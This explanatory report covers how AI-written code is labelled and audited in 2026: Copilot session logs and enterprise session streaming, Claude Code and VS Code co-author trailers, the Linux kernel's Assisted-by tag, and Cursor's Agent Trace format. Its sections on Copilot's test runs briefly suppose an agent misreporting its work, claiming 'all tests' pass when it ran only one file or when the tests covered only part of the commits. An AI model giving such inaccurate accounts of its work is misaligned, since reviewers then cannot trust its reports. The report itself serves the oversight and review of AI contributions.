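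Before concluding that Copilot never ran the tests again, the reviewer should expand any subagent activity after 14:07, since it could contain a second run. The conclusion also depends on the log being complete. If GitHub had lost an entry for a test run at 14:08, the log would look the same as it does in the table. Rerunning the tests avoids this problem because the result does not depend on the log.

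The log remains useful after a fresh run of the tests. If the tests fail because a library is missing, the setup output may show that Copilot had installed it. If Copilot said it ran "all tests" but ran only the invoice tests, the recorded command would show that it ran a single file. The reviewer still has to read the tests to find out whether they cover credit notes.

### Several commits and several prompts

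Copilot could instead have committed the invoice fix at 14:06 and the credit-note fix at 14:08. Both commits would have Copilot's signature and a link to the log. The tests would have covered only the first commit, but the pull request's "All tests pass" would appear to apply to both.

GitHub's earlier guide described the link as leading to the session logs "for that commit", while the current guide refers only to "the session logs". Neither explains whether the link opens at the point where Copilot made the commit. If it opens the whole session, the reader has to use the edits and pushes to work out which part belongs to which commit. Otherwise, someone reviewing only the invoice fix could think Ana's message about credit notes was one of the instructions for that fix.

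The co-author line doesn't help here because it names the person who started the task. GitHub's earlier guide also mentions users who prompt Copilot to work on another user's session, so a commit that credits only Ana could result from a colleague's request. That request would appear among the prompts in the log, but GitHub's guides do not specify whether the log names who sent each prompt.

Sessions can also move between devices. In GitHub's example, a developer starts a session in the desktop app, steers it from a phone, reads the log in a browser and finishes in a terminal. GitHub keeps the conversation together as long as the session runs in one of its cloud sandboxes. This makes the log a more useful record of what the developer asked for, and when, than the developer's memory.

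A user can stop Copilot at any time, even before its final checks, and GitHub keeps the commits that Copilot has already pushed. If Ana had pressed Stop just after an early push, the branch would hold a signed commit with a working link, and only the log would show that she had stopped the session before any tests ran.

### Streaming sessions to a company's own store

In July 2026 GitHub introduced a preview that lets Enterprise Cloud customers keep session data outside GitHub if their developers use managed accounts, which the customer controls. The data includes prompts, responses and tool calls from the cloud agent and from Copilot in the terminal, VS Code, Visual Studio and other supported editors.

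Once an administrator turns the feature on, the company can have GitHub stream the data to a system it chooses, such as its security monitoring software or Microsoft's compliance service, Purview. The company can also request the data through an API, but each request returns only data from the previous 48 hours.

The 48-hour limit applies to these API requests, not to the stream or the log on GitHub. If a company uses only the API and learns on Friday that a change from Monday was faulty, it can no longer retrieve Monday's records through the API, although the log of a cloud session should still be on GitHub. A program that requested the data every day would avoid this gap unless it failed for more than two days.

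The company can detect later changes to GitHub's log, such as a missing entry, by comparing the log with its own copy. The copy also survives if a developer's account closes or the company leaves GitHub. It may matter more for local sessions, because developers can delete them. GitHub streams all session data for the enterprise, so a local session that a developer has not shared with colleagues may still reach their employer.

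But GitHub supplies both versions. If its software fails to record a test run, the entry will be missing from both, and comparing them won't reveal the omission. A company that wants to use its copy as evidence also has to protect it from tampering by its own staff. GitHub lists prompts, responses and tool calls as examples of the data but doesn't mention tool outputs, so a company should check that test results are included before relying on them.

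A gap in the company's copy may also have an innocent cause. Administrators set up the session stream in the same place as the stream for GitHub's audit log, which records actions such as creating a pull request. GitHub warns that some audit log events may arrive twice, and that a company has six days to repair a misconfigured stream to avoid losing events. If session records follow the same rules, a missing day could mean that nobody fixed the stream in time.

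A company can also use the audit log to find a session. When an agent's session causes an event, GitHub marks the actor as an agent and records who initiated the event and the session's unique identifier. An investigator can therefore go from the creation of a pull request to the session behind it, even if a squash merge removed the link in the commit trailer.

A volunteer who maintains a public project under a personal account can't use any of this. If Copilot submits a change, the volunteer can open the link to the session log and rerun the tests, but has no second copy of the log to compare with GitHub's.

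## Co-author lines in Claude Code and Visual Studio Code

Copilot cloud agent can link each commit to a log because GitHub runs the agent and stores the log. Agents that run on a developer's own machine often leave only a co-author line in the commit message. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, adds this line when it makes a commit itself. Visual Studio Code (VS Code) can add one when a person commits code that an AI helped to write. Microsoft turned this on by default in April 2026, and some developers found lines crediting Copilot for work they had done alone.

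### How Claude Code labels its work

If the agent on Ana's laptop had been Claude Code with its default settings, her commit might have looked like this:

```
Fix rounding error in invoice totals

Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 4.6 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

Ana is still the author and committer, because Claude Code commits with her Git settings. The trailer includes the model's name, but Copilot's author line does not. When Claude Code opens a pull request, it also adds the footer "Generated with Claude Code" to the description, with a link to the product.

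If a team learns that one model tends to make a certain mistake, it can search its commit history for that model's name. But more than one model may have contributed to a commit. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's settings, users can switch models mid-session and choose models for subagents and for an "advisor" tool. One model might plan a change and another make the edits, but Ana's trailer would still list only one of them.

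A setting called `attribution` controls the text on commits and pull requests. Users can write whatever they like in each part:

```
{
  "attribution": {
    "commit": "Co-Authored-By: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>",
    "pr": ""
  }
}
```

These settings would keep the co-author line but drop the model's name, and the empty `pr` text would remove the footer from pull requests. An empty `commit` text removes the trailer. Anthropic's own example replaces the trailer with the text "Generated with Claude Code". People would understand this just as well, but a program that searches for co-authors would miss it because it lacks a trailer's `Key: value` form.

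OpenAI's Codex CLI has a similar setting, `commit_attribution`, which holds the text of its co-author line. An empty text turns the line off.

Suppose Ana's team wants a label on every commit that Claude Code makes. The team can put the setting in a file in the repository, so everyone who clones the project gets it. Ana can still override it with a private project settings file. When Claude Code creates that file, it configures Git to ignore it, so her colleagues would not see the change. Claude Code also reloads most settings while it is running, so she could probably turn the label off partway through a session, leaving only some of its commits labeled.

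A company can go further with managed settings, which its staff cannot override. Since version 2.1.169, however, Claude Code has dropped any invalid entry in these settings, recorded a warning and enforced the rest. Some security settings instead become stricter when they contain a mistake, but `attribution` is not one of them. A typo could therefore leave a company without its label until somebody noticed the warning.

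Managed settings also control only the text that Claude Code writes. Ana can amend the commit to delete the trailer before she pushes it. She can also let Claude Code edit the files and then run `git commit` herself, as many programmers do to check the changes first. That commit would have no trailer, even though the agent wrote all the code and nobody tried to hide it.

Conversely, if Ana writes the fix by hand and asks Claude Code to commit it, the default trailer names Claude as a co-author of the commit, even though Claude wrote only the message.

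### Session links and expiring transcripts

Claude Code adds a second trailer, `Claude-Session`, to commits from sessions on Anthropic's web service or under Remote Control, which lets a user follow and steer a session from another device. The trailer links to the session on claude.ai. A user can remove it, like any trailer, by amending the commit before pushing.

Like Copilot's `Agent-Logs-Url`, this trailer links to a session but doesn't bind the commit to the session's contents. A copied link can be harder to detect than a copied Copilot link. If Ana uses Remote Control with the agent on her laptop, any signature on the commit comes from her own key, so readers can't check for a signature from the agent's service.

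Reviewers also need permission to open the session. Their access to the code comes from the hosting platform, but the session belongs to someone's claude.ai account, so a reviewer who can read the code may not be able to read the session. A team that plans to rely on these links should check that someone other than the session's owner can open one.

An ordinary terminal session gets no link. Claude Code keeps the transcript on the user's machine, so a reviewer has to ask the developer for it. By default, Claude Code deletes session files more than 30 days old when it starts up. Users can change that period to as little as one day or stop Claude Code from writing transcripts.

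Most code lasts much longer than thirty days. If Ana commits the invoice fix on 1 September and a customer finds a fault in it in mid-October, the commit will still name Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the transcript will probably be gone if she has used Claude Code since the start of October. Unless she saved a copy, nobody will be able to look up what she asked for or which tests the agent ran.

Before version 2.1.203, Claude Code went back to the 30-day limit if it could not read or parse a settings file, and could delete transcripts that the user had meant to keep longer. It now pauses deletion and displays a warning, except where managed settings specify a period. A company that chose to keep transcripts for a year could still be missing some from before this fix.

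### How VS Code came to credit Copilot by default

In VS Code, the person at the keyboard often makes the commit, so the editor has to work out whether any of the code came from an AI. Microsoft introduced a setting for this, `git.addAICoAuthor`, in version 1.110, released on 4 March 2026. Microsoft's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026) lists three values:

- `off`, the default, adds nothing.
- `chatAndAgent` adds a co-author line for code from Copilot Chat or agent mode.
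- `all` adds the line for any AI-generated code, including inline completions, the suggestions that appear as a programmer types.

The line reads `Co-authored-by: Copilot <copilot@github.com>`. VS Code adds it only to commits the user makes in the editor, not to those made on the command line or in other Git programs.

Courtney Webster, a product manager at Microsoft, proposed turning the setting on. Arthur's *VS Code Now Credits Copilot on Every Commit by Default* dates her pull request to 15 April and gives its title as "Enabling ai co author by default". According to It's FOSS, the pull request changed only the default value, from `off` to `all`, and Dmitriy Vasyura of the VS Code team reviewed and merged it on 16 April. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* gives the same date for the switch.

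TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* instead traces the problem to a change in March. Microsoft's release notes show that the setting was added in March but was off by default. Users began to receive the new default with version 1.117 on 22 April.

| Version | Release date in 2026 | Default | Do the release notes mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.110 | 4 March | Off | Yes |
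| 1.117 | 22 April | On, for all AI-generated code | No |
| 1.118 | 29 April | On, at least for chat and agents | Yes |
| 1.119 | 6 May | Off | No |

It's FOSS reports that Microsoft merged the change without a release note. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.117* (2026) does not mention it, so developers who installed that version and read its notes had no warning. A week later, Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026) announced it in a section headed "Copilot added as a Git co-author by default". That section was there on the day of the release, so Microsoft did not add it in response to the later press coverage.

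The announcement also describes a narrower change than the pull request. It refers to "chat and agent workflows", which matches the value `chatAndAgent`, but Webster's change had set the default to `all`. Either Microsoft had narrowed the default by then, or the notes didn't mention inline completions. The difference matters because inline completions caused many of the complaints.

### Credit for a typo, and for nothing

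In a Hacker News thread, *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, the user dhimmel describes getting the co-author line after autocomplete renamed one variable. Another user, adithyassekhar, got it after accepting a suggested typo fix in a changelog. Both had used an AI feature, so VS Code was doing what Microsoft had said `all` would do. They objected to the word "co-author" for such small contributions.

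Other developers got the co-author line on commits they had written without AI. *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage*, on the FreeBSD forum, quotes a comment from someone who was not using Copilot and had switched on `chat.disableAIFeatures`, the setting meant to turn off all of VS Code's AI features. VS Code still added Copilot as a co-author.

Vasyura accepted that this was wrong. In the comment TechRadar quotes, he wrote that the setting should not be on when AI features are disabled, and that "it should not be reporting changes that were not done by AI". So the setting stayed on even when users had turned AI off, and VS Code sometimes credited AI with a person's work. His comment does not give a cause for the second fault. Webster's pull request changed only the default, so both faults had probably been in the feature since March, when few people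 had turned it on.

It is hard to tell how often VS Code credited Copilot for purely human work. Some people who thought they had used no AI may have accepted a completion without counting it as AI, as adithyassekhar seems to have done at first. Accounts also differ on when the co-author line appears. Mossdorf says it appears if someone has used a Copilot feature for the change, while Arthur says it appears on every commit, whoever wrote the code. Microsoft meant the feature to work as Mossdorf describes. Vasyura confirmed in a comment that it sometimes failed, but not that it added the line to every commit.

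The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* reports a concern that the co-author line did not appear in the window where developers write the commit message, so they would have seen it only in the finished commit.

Arthur reports that a Hacker News discussion of the pull request had drawn 646 comments by early May. Vasyura promised to fix the faults and return the default to `off` in version 1.119. TechRadar reports that Microsoft made the change and that VS Code now adds the line only if users opt in. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026) mentions neither the new default nor any fixes for the faults. Anyone who turns the setting on may want to make a commit by hand first and check whether Copilot appears on it.

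The update could not remove the false lines from existing commits. Many of these lines will stay, because deleting them would mean rewriting history that colleagues already share.

A reader also can't pick them out by date. Microsoft releases VS Code gradually, so some people received 1.117 after 22 April, and others will have kept using it after 6 May. Git does not record which version of an editor someone used. A Copilot line from that spring could result from an agent's work, a single accepted word or a fault in VS Code, and the commit looks the same in each case.

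### Two ways to be wrong

A co-author line can mislead readers by its absence as well as by its presence. These are some of the ways in which each can happen:

| | An agent wrote code in the commit | No agent wrote code in the commit |
|---|---|---|
| **The line is there** | Claude Code edited the files and made the commit | VS Code added the line by mistake; Claude Code committed a person's work; someone copied the line from another commit |
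| **The line is missing** | The developer committed the agent's work from the command line; someone turned the label off; a squash merge dropped it | A person wrote and committed the code |

A missing co-author line is therefore particularly weak evidence that no agent was used, because many ordinary habits keep the line from being added. If Ana works with an agent in VS Code but always commits from a terminal, VS Code will never add the line to her commits, whatever value she has chosen for the setting.

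A co-author line does not show that an agent wrote the code, but it is usually better evidence than a missing line, because few people have a reason to invent an AI co-author. Its reliability depends on how it was added. Claude Code adds its line to commits that the agent makes, so by default the line at least shows that someone was running the agent. VS Code has to detect where the code came from, and in spring 2026 it sometimes got this wrong.

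The default setting affects both false credits and missing ones. With `git.addAICoAuthor` off by default, a Copilot line is more likely to be accurate because somebody chose to have it, but most AI-assisted commits from VS Code will have no line. Turning it on for everyone labels more of these commits, but also applies any detection mistakes to more people's work. Microsoft's return to `off` reduced the number of false credits, but also the number of true ones. Better detection would have reduced the false credits without losing true ones.

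Whether a false co-author line is worse than a missing one depends on what the reader wants to know. If a security team learns that an agent has been writing unsafe password checks and searches for all its commits, a false line wastes a few minutes, but a missing one could leave a vulnerability in the product. If a manager uses the same search to find out who broke a ban on AI tools, the false line does more damage.

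Even a correct Copilot line from VS Code does not identify the company whose model wrote the code, because version 1.117 also let business customers connect models from Google, OpenAI and others to the editor's chat. The line omits the model's name, although since version 1.119 the chat window has displayed the actual model behind each response from Copilot's command-line tool and from the Claude agent in VS Code. Users can have the editor send a trace of each request, with the model calls and tool calls that followed, to monitoring software, but the co-author line does not link to the trace.

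### Disclosure or advertising

Vasyura apologised for the feature's faults but defended its purpose. TechRadar quotes him as saying that the team wanted to support "functionality that some customers expect" for AI-generated code. A company may need to know how much of its code came from an AI, and a trailer is an easy way to keep track. It is copied with the repository, and anyone can search for it years later without special software. On the FreeBSD forum, one user had little sympathy for the complaints and wondered whether some developers had been concealing their use of AI.

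The Decoder reports that many critics suspected Microsoft of another motive, inflating Copilot's usage figures. Microsoft can measure Copilot use on its own servers, so it doesn't need commit messages for that. But outsiders count these lines, including Claude Code's, to estimate how much work each product does, so a line on every developer's commits could make Copilot look more popular. The way Microsoft made the change didn't help, since a product manager proposed it and an engineer approved it without any description, according to The Decoder. That may suggest an attempt at promotion, but it is equally consistent with a team that thought the change was too small to need explaining.

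The complaint about advertising is stronger against a pull request footer, which shows every reviewer a product's name and a link to it. The co-author line also publicizes the product, but readers need the name to know which tool someone used. Claude Code has separate settings for commits and pull requests, so users can keep the line and drop the footer. A team that finds the wording too promotional can write its own.

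False credit has more serious consequences than publicity. As Windows Central's headline suggests, a developer whose employer forbids AI tools could lose their job over a line that VS Code added by mistake. Proving their innocence would be hard, because a developer who had used no AI would have no session log to show, and a suspicious employer might conclude that they had deleted it. The Decoder also mentions worries about copyright. The US Copyright Office registers only works of human authorship, so a company might not want its records to name a machine as co-author of code that a person wrote. The trailer is only a convention for giving credit and doesn't determine legal authorship, but it could be awkward to explain in a dispute.

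Other developers object to the word "co-author" even when the AI did contribute. The developer dhimmel argues that if changing one variable name is co-authorship, then every program that automatically reformats code should also add itself as a co-author. The comparison works well for a one-word completion. It is less convincing for an agent that has written an entire fix from a one-line request, because the agent, unlike a formatter, makes decisions that the programmer may never have considered.

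This objection rests on the view that whoever commits the code is responsible for all of it, whatever tools they used. Claude cannot explain a decision, fix a bug or take some of the blame the way a human co-author can, and a developer might be tempted to treat its name on a commit as an excuse. On this view, it is safest to name only the developer in the commit message.

But a project can name the tool and still make the person responsible. Ana's name is already on the author line of her commit, and a trailer underneath doesn't change that. Reviewers who know that an agent wrote the code can still hold her to account for it and ask whether she has read it. Most of the difficulty comes from the `Co-authored-by` trailer, which people invented for sharing credit between colleagues. A project can choose a different word, as the Linux kernel has done with its `Assisted-by` tag.

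## The Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag and human sign-off

For less than a year, Linux kernel developers asked contributors to add an `Assisted-by` tag to AI-assisted work. The rule entered the kernel's main source tree in February 2026 and was gone from its published documentation by 5 November. An older rule, still in force, requires a person to sign off on every change and forbids AI agents from doing so.

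### What a sign-off certifies

Kernel developers mostly send their changes by email. A contributor posts a patch, which is a commit formatted as an email, to a public mailing list. Others comment on it, and the maintainer of that part of the kernel applies it to their own repository. This creates a new commit without any signature the original had. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, then merges the maintainers' work into the main version, called "mainline".

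Every patch needs a trailer like this one:

```
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com>
```

Despite its name, the line is plain text and involves no key. Ana can type it or have Git add it with the `-s` option. By including it she certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement about her right to contribute the code. Kernel developers adopted the DCO in 2004, after the company SCO claimed that Linux contained code it owned. Ana certifies that at least one of these is true:

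- She wrote the patch, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence.
- She based it on earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, has a licence allowing her to submit it with her changes.
- Someone who had certified the same things gave it to her, and she has not changed it.

She also agrees that the project can keep a public record of the contribution and her sign-off indefinitely.

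Each maintainer who passes the patch on adds another sign-off line. For example, the commit that introduced the kernel's AI rules has sign-offs from Sasha Levin, who wrote it, and Jonathan Corbet, the documentation maintainer who applied it. Readers can still see years later who vouched for the change and who accepted it.

### The rule for AI tools

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, as released with Linux 7.0, prohibits agents from adding `Signed-off-by` on the grounds that only humans can legally certify the DCO. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. These requirements go further than the DCO, which covers the right to submit code but not the code's quality or whether the submitter has read it.

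A reader can't tell from the commit whether Ana followed the rule. If the agent on her laptop runs `git commit -s`, Git adds the same `Signed-off-by` line she would have added herself.

The document also asked contributors to disclose their tools in this format:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

Its example was:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
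```

The first part names the agent and the model version. The rest is optional and lists specialised analysis tools. In this example, they are Coccinelle, which finds and rewrites patterns in C code, and Sparse, which checks kernel code for certain kinds of error. Contributors were to leave out basic tools such as Git, compilers and editors. The tag's stated purpose was to track the changing role of AI in kernel development.

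Many contributors run the script `checkpatch.pl` on a patch before sending it. Levin's *checkpatch: add support for Assisted-by tag* (2026) proposed that the script warn about any `Assisted-by` line that did not start with two pieces of text joined by a colon. This check would not catch an invented model name or a missing tag.

### From the first proposals to Linux 7.0

The debate grew out of Levin's June 2025 talk. According to Corbet (2025), who also writes for the Linux news site LWN, the talk covered a kernel patch that Levin had generated with a large language model (LLM). The following month, Levin proposed adding configuration files to the kernel instructing agents to name themselves in a `Co-developed-by` trailer. To test this, he asked Claude whether it had to attribute its commits, and it answered yes and cited the file. This showed that Claude had read the instruction, but not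 that it would always follow it.

In his reply, Mauro Carvalho Chehab objected to the word "developed". In Levin's example, the model had corrected "dont" to "don't" in a comment, which any spellchecker could do. The next spring, VS Code users made much the same complaint about co-author lines.

Another July 2025 proposal, David Alan Gilbert's *docs: submitting-patches*, suggested a `Generated-by` trailer for patches with a substantial generated part, and asked contributors to put the prompt in the commit message where possible. Gilbert wanted other developers to learn from the prompts which techniques worked. Reviewers could also have compared the code with the prompt, although contributors could have shortened or rewritten the prompt before pasting it in.

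By November a draft of the kernel's README file included `Assisted-by` and a list of examples to avoid, including `Assisted-by: AI`, which was marked as too vague. Kees Cook, another kernel developer, agreed with Corbet that there was no consensus on tags yet, and asked to leave this part out until developers had met in person.

Kernel maintainers met at the Maintainers Summit in Tokyo late in 2025. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the participants agreed that a human must be accountable for each patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin offered to write this down but did not promise to enforce it. Torvalds doubted that disclosure needed its own tag and thought a sentence in the commit message would be enough.

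Levin's *README: add AI Coding Assistants section* put the rules in the README. Corbet expected the rules to grow until they dominated a file meant for humans, so Levin moved them to a separate document and left a notice in the README telling any LLM to read that document. Corbet applied the patch when nobody objected, and according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*, Torvalds merged it into mainline on 10 February 2026.

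### From a model name to "LLM"

On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner, in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, asked why the kernel needed to know which assistant someone had used. He complained that its Git history had begun to work like free advertising for AI companies, and wondered if the plan was to publish statistics on the most popular models. His patch kept the tag but removed the names:

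```
Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse
```

Jakub Kicinski (2026), who helps maintain the kernel's networking code, replied that he felt the same way and had already set up his Git scripts to strip the tags. He could do this because maintainers create the final commits, so a contributor could follow the rule and still have an unlabelled commit in mainline.

The next day Jeff Layton, a developer at Red Hat, proposed removing the requirement. He argued that many people did not follow it, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the kernel's stable releases, wanted more people to follow the rule instead, and already found the tag useful in the areas he looked after. In a message quoted in another reply, he explained that he wanted to know when someone had used an LLM so that he could review the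 patch accordingly, and did not care about the LLM's name. If he suspected that a contributor had left the tag out, he could ask, and anyone who lied would be to blame.

Corbet (2026) thought many people broke the rule because they did not know about it. The notice in the README may have helped with agents that read it and wrote their own commit messages, but it could not help when a person copied code from a chat window.

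Theodore Ts'o, quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026), objected to including model names because some developers use unreleased models whose names are secret. Laurent Pinchart, founder of the software company Ideas on Board, wanted contributors to explain how they had used the LLM. In a message quoted by Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), he suggested adding a short comment to the tag, such as "generate some test cases". A comment like this would be more useful to a reviewer than a model name, because LLM-written tests need different scrutiny from LLM-written locking code.

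Corbet (2026) reposted Brauner's patch on 22 July. The policy had come from the kernel's Technical Advisory Board, and Corbet was nervous about changing it without a clear consensus. He said at least one maintainer was stripping the tags, which seemed to undermine the policy, and asked if the shorter form would be enough to stop this. Carvalho Chehab and David Hildenbrand approved the patch. Konstantin Ryabitsev had no objection, but showed that an agent could easily learn to list what it was used for, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`.

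The shorter wording was in a kernel developer's source tree by 7 September. It probably reached mainline by then or soon afterwards, because Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* described `Assisted-by: LLM` in October as the tag in use. This wording is almost the same as the one rejected as too vague in the README draft.

### Dropping the tag

The shorter tag did not last long. The next Maintainers Summit took place in Prague on 8 October. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) relays LWN's report of the meeting. According to that report, 1,884 of the 18,533 changes made for Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test release had the tag, or about 10%. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that around 90% of contributors now used LLMs.

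These figures don't measure the rate of compliance. Airlie was guessing about people rather than patches, and someone who uses an LLM may not use it for every patch. If Kicinski was still stripping tags, the count also missed some patches whose authors had disclosed their tools. But the maintainers didn't need a compliance rate to agree that they could infer nothing from a missing tag.

Corbet told the meeting that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Some contributors knew the rule but didn't disclose their AI use because they feared a backlash, and Torvalds worried that a mandatory tag could put people off the tools. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful. The fear of a backlash is a good reason to doubt that stricter enforcement would have worked. If reviewers are harder on tagged patches, contributors who are honest about using AI face more scrutiny, and others learn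 to leave the tag out.

The next day, Levin posted a patch to remove the tag, and Linuxiac reports that Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. Pinchart did not support it, arguing that a rule makes the project's expectations clear even if some people ignore it. He pointed out that the kernel had always had contributors who cheated and had always rejected their work. He feared that without a rule, submitters would push back when a maintainer asked about AI.

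Torvalds replied on 13 October that if tools were grounds for doubting someone's competence, Pinchart should give up compilers too. He wrote that the kernel would not forbid tools for particular tasks, and "I expect people to understand what they are doing." This was a weak answer because Pinchart had asked for disclosure, not a ban. Torvalds gave a better answer in January, when Stoakes wanted the new document to address "slop" (careless AI output). Torvalds said documentation would not fix the problem because people who send slop don't label it.

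Levin's patch was still pending in mid-October. By 5 November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer had a section on attribution. The change most likely went in during the two weeks when Torvalds accepted new work for Linux 7.4, which It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* dates to the end of October. The ban on agents signing off and the four duties of the human submitter did not change.

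The kernel project has dropped a fixed label, but it still asks contributors to explain how they made a patch. A separate kernel document on generated content still applied, and according to Linuxiac, Levin's patch did not change it. Pinchart had pointed out in July that this document also calls for contributors to disclose code-generation tools. Some reports therefore go too far in describing the change as the end of required disclosure. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* says that authors no longer have to disclose that they used an AI tool.

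The Summit suggested using the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches, to explain how an LLM was used. Layton had suggested the same in July, in a message that Hildenbrand (2026) quotes, because a cover letter has room for the explanation. Torvalds provided an example the same week as the Summit. On 11 October developers noticed a series of his that speeds up reading from files. Its description says that, under his direction, Claude Code wrote the code and test programs, did the review and wrote the first draft of the text. This detail is far more useful to a reviewer than `Assisted-by: LLM`.

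A cover letter is an email and not part of the commit, so someone who clones the kernel gets every trailer but none of the letters. Some commits, including Levin's original one, include the identifier of the email that contained the patch, which a reader can use to find the discussion in the list's public archive. Counting AI-assisted patches this way would be slow because contributors can describe their tools in any words they like.

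### A responsible person and no session record

Under the kernel's rule, if a patch breaks something, maintainers can ask the person who signed off why it works as it does, and stop accepting that person's patches if the answers are poor. matplotlib's maintainers, by contrast, had nobody to question about MJ Rathbun's pull request. The kernel's current document avoids that situation by prohibiting AI assistants from sending anything themselves.

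Neither the sign-off nor the tag records a session, a prompt or a tool's output. For bug fixes, the kernel project asks instead for evidence that others can check. An assistant must try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug, and test its fix against that program or repeat the whole analysis. A reviewer can then run the reproducer on the final code. If the assistant could not build or test the fix, it must say so, because maintainers waste time on untested work.

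A reproducer doesn't show where the code came from. Suppose a company claims that Ana's patch copies its proprietary driver. Her sign-off makes her responsible for the code under the kernel's rules, but she may not know whether the model reproduced the driver from its training data, and she couldn't have found out by reading the patch carefully. A session log could at least show whether she had pasted the driver into her prompt, but Claude Code, for example, may have deleted the log by then.

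Understanding is also hard to verify. In another recent case, Torvalds used LLM tools to understand a reported bug because he couldn't follow the obscure code himself. A test program confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013. That seems a sensible use of the tools, and it shows that an LLM can supply part of the understanding he expects of contributors. Maintainers have to judge from the patch and the author's answers whether that understanding is good enough.

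The best reason to record the model, as with Claude Code's co-author line, is that developers can search for its name if they later find that it tends to make a particular mistake. The original tag allowed this, but `Assisted-by: LLM` did not. Because only a tenth of changes had the tag, however, the search would have missed many relevant patches, and developers would have had to look for the mistake itself throughout the code. Given this limited benefit, the complaints about advertising and secret model names were enough to persuade the maintainers.

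### Projects with stricter rules

Other open-source projects have tried to keep AI-generated code out. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned it in 2024 because of copyright risk, poor quality and ethical concerns. NetBSD, another operating system, treats it as "tainted", and It's FOSS reports that contributors need written approval from the core developers to add any. *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the computer maker System76 has banned AI content in its COSMIC desktop.

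These projects also depend on contributors' honesty, because maintainers can rarely tell from a finished patch how someone wrote it. A ban may make disclosure less likely, since a contributor who admits to using AI will have the patch rejected. A ban does settle the dispute between Pinchart and Torvalds over expectations, because maintainers can refuse AI-generated work without finding a fault in it. NetBSD's approval rule could also leave a record of each exception.

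The policy of Mesa, which develops graphics drivers, is closer to the kernel's. According to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026), Mesa's developers allow generated code but require people to understand what they submit, a rule they adopted after a bad experience with an AI-generated contribution.

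## Agent Trace and Git AI: tying individual lines to a conversation

The marks used by GitHub, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Linux kernel apply to a whole commit or patch. This works well enough when an agent wrote all of it, but a person and an agent often edit the same file before anyone commits. Two projects record authorship line by line instead. Agent Trace, from Cursor, is a draft format for listing which lines came from which conversation with a model. Git AI is a free, open-source Git extension that makes such lists while a developer works.

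### One label for two authors

Suppose Ana's commit contains a ten-line rounding function written by the agent and a table of tax rates she typed herself. The co-author line would be the same whether the agent had written everything or only one line. If a customer later finds a wrong tax rate, a colleague who sees Claude's name on the commit may waste an hour looking for a prompt that never existed. A commit can also combine work from several sessions, such as one for the function and another, with a different model, for its tests.

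The command `git blame` shows the last commit to change each line of a file, along with that commit's author. It can't distinguish between authors within a single commit, because every line gets Ana's name. Agent Trace and Git AI both use `git blame` to find the commit, then use a separate record to identify each line's author.

### The Agent Trace record

Cursor published the draft in January 2026. In late November Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) was still at version 0.1.0 and open for comments. Each record is a short text in JSON, a common data format. This invented one describes the agent's ten lines, with some values taken from Cursor's examples:

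```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "550e8400-e29b-41d4-a716-446655440000",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-01T14:04:00Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "a1b2c3d4e5f6a7b8c9d0e1f2a3b4c5d6e7f8a9b0"
  },
  "files": [{
    "path": "invoice.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "(address of the conversation)",
      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
        "model_id": "anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101"
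      },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 11,
        "end_line": 20,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:9f2e8a1b"
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

| Field | What it holds | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | The version of the format | Yes |
| `id`, `timestamp` | A unique identifier and the time of recording | Yes |
| `vcs` | The version control system and the revision, which in Git is the commit's hash | No |
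| `path` | The file's location in the repository | Yes |
| `url` | An address for looking up the conversation | No |
| `type` | `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown` | Only if the record has a `contributor` |
| `model_id` | The model's provider and name | No |
| `start_line`, `end_line` | The first and last line of a range | Yes, for each range |
| `content_hash` | A hash of the text in that range | No |

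A record can list several conversations for a file, each with several ranges, so it can divide the file between two sessions and Ana. The line numbers are positions in the recorded commit. If someone later adds five lines at the top of the file, line 11 becomes line 16, but the record still contains 11. To look up a line, a tool runs `git blame` to get the commit and the line's original number, then finds the record for that commit and the range that includes the number.

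The fields that link a record to its session are all optional. Cursor's example of a minimal valid record contains only a file, lines 1 to 50 and the word `ai`, with no commit, model or conversation. Such a record locates the AI's code more precisely than a co-author line does, but otherwise gives less information.

The record also has no obvious place for deleted code, such as a security check that an agent removed. Cursor counts a deletion as a contribution, but a range needs line numbers in the recorded commit, and a deleted line has no number there.

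### What Cursor leaves to toolmakers

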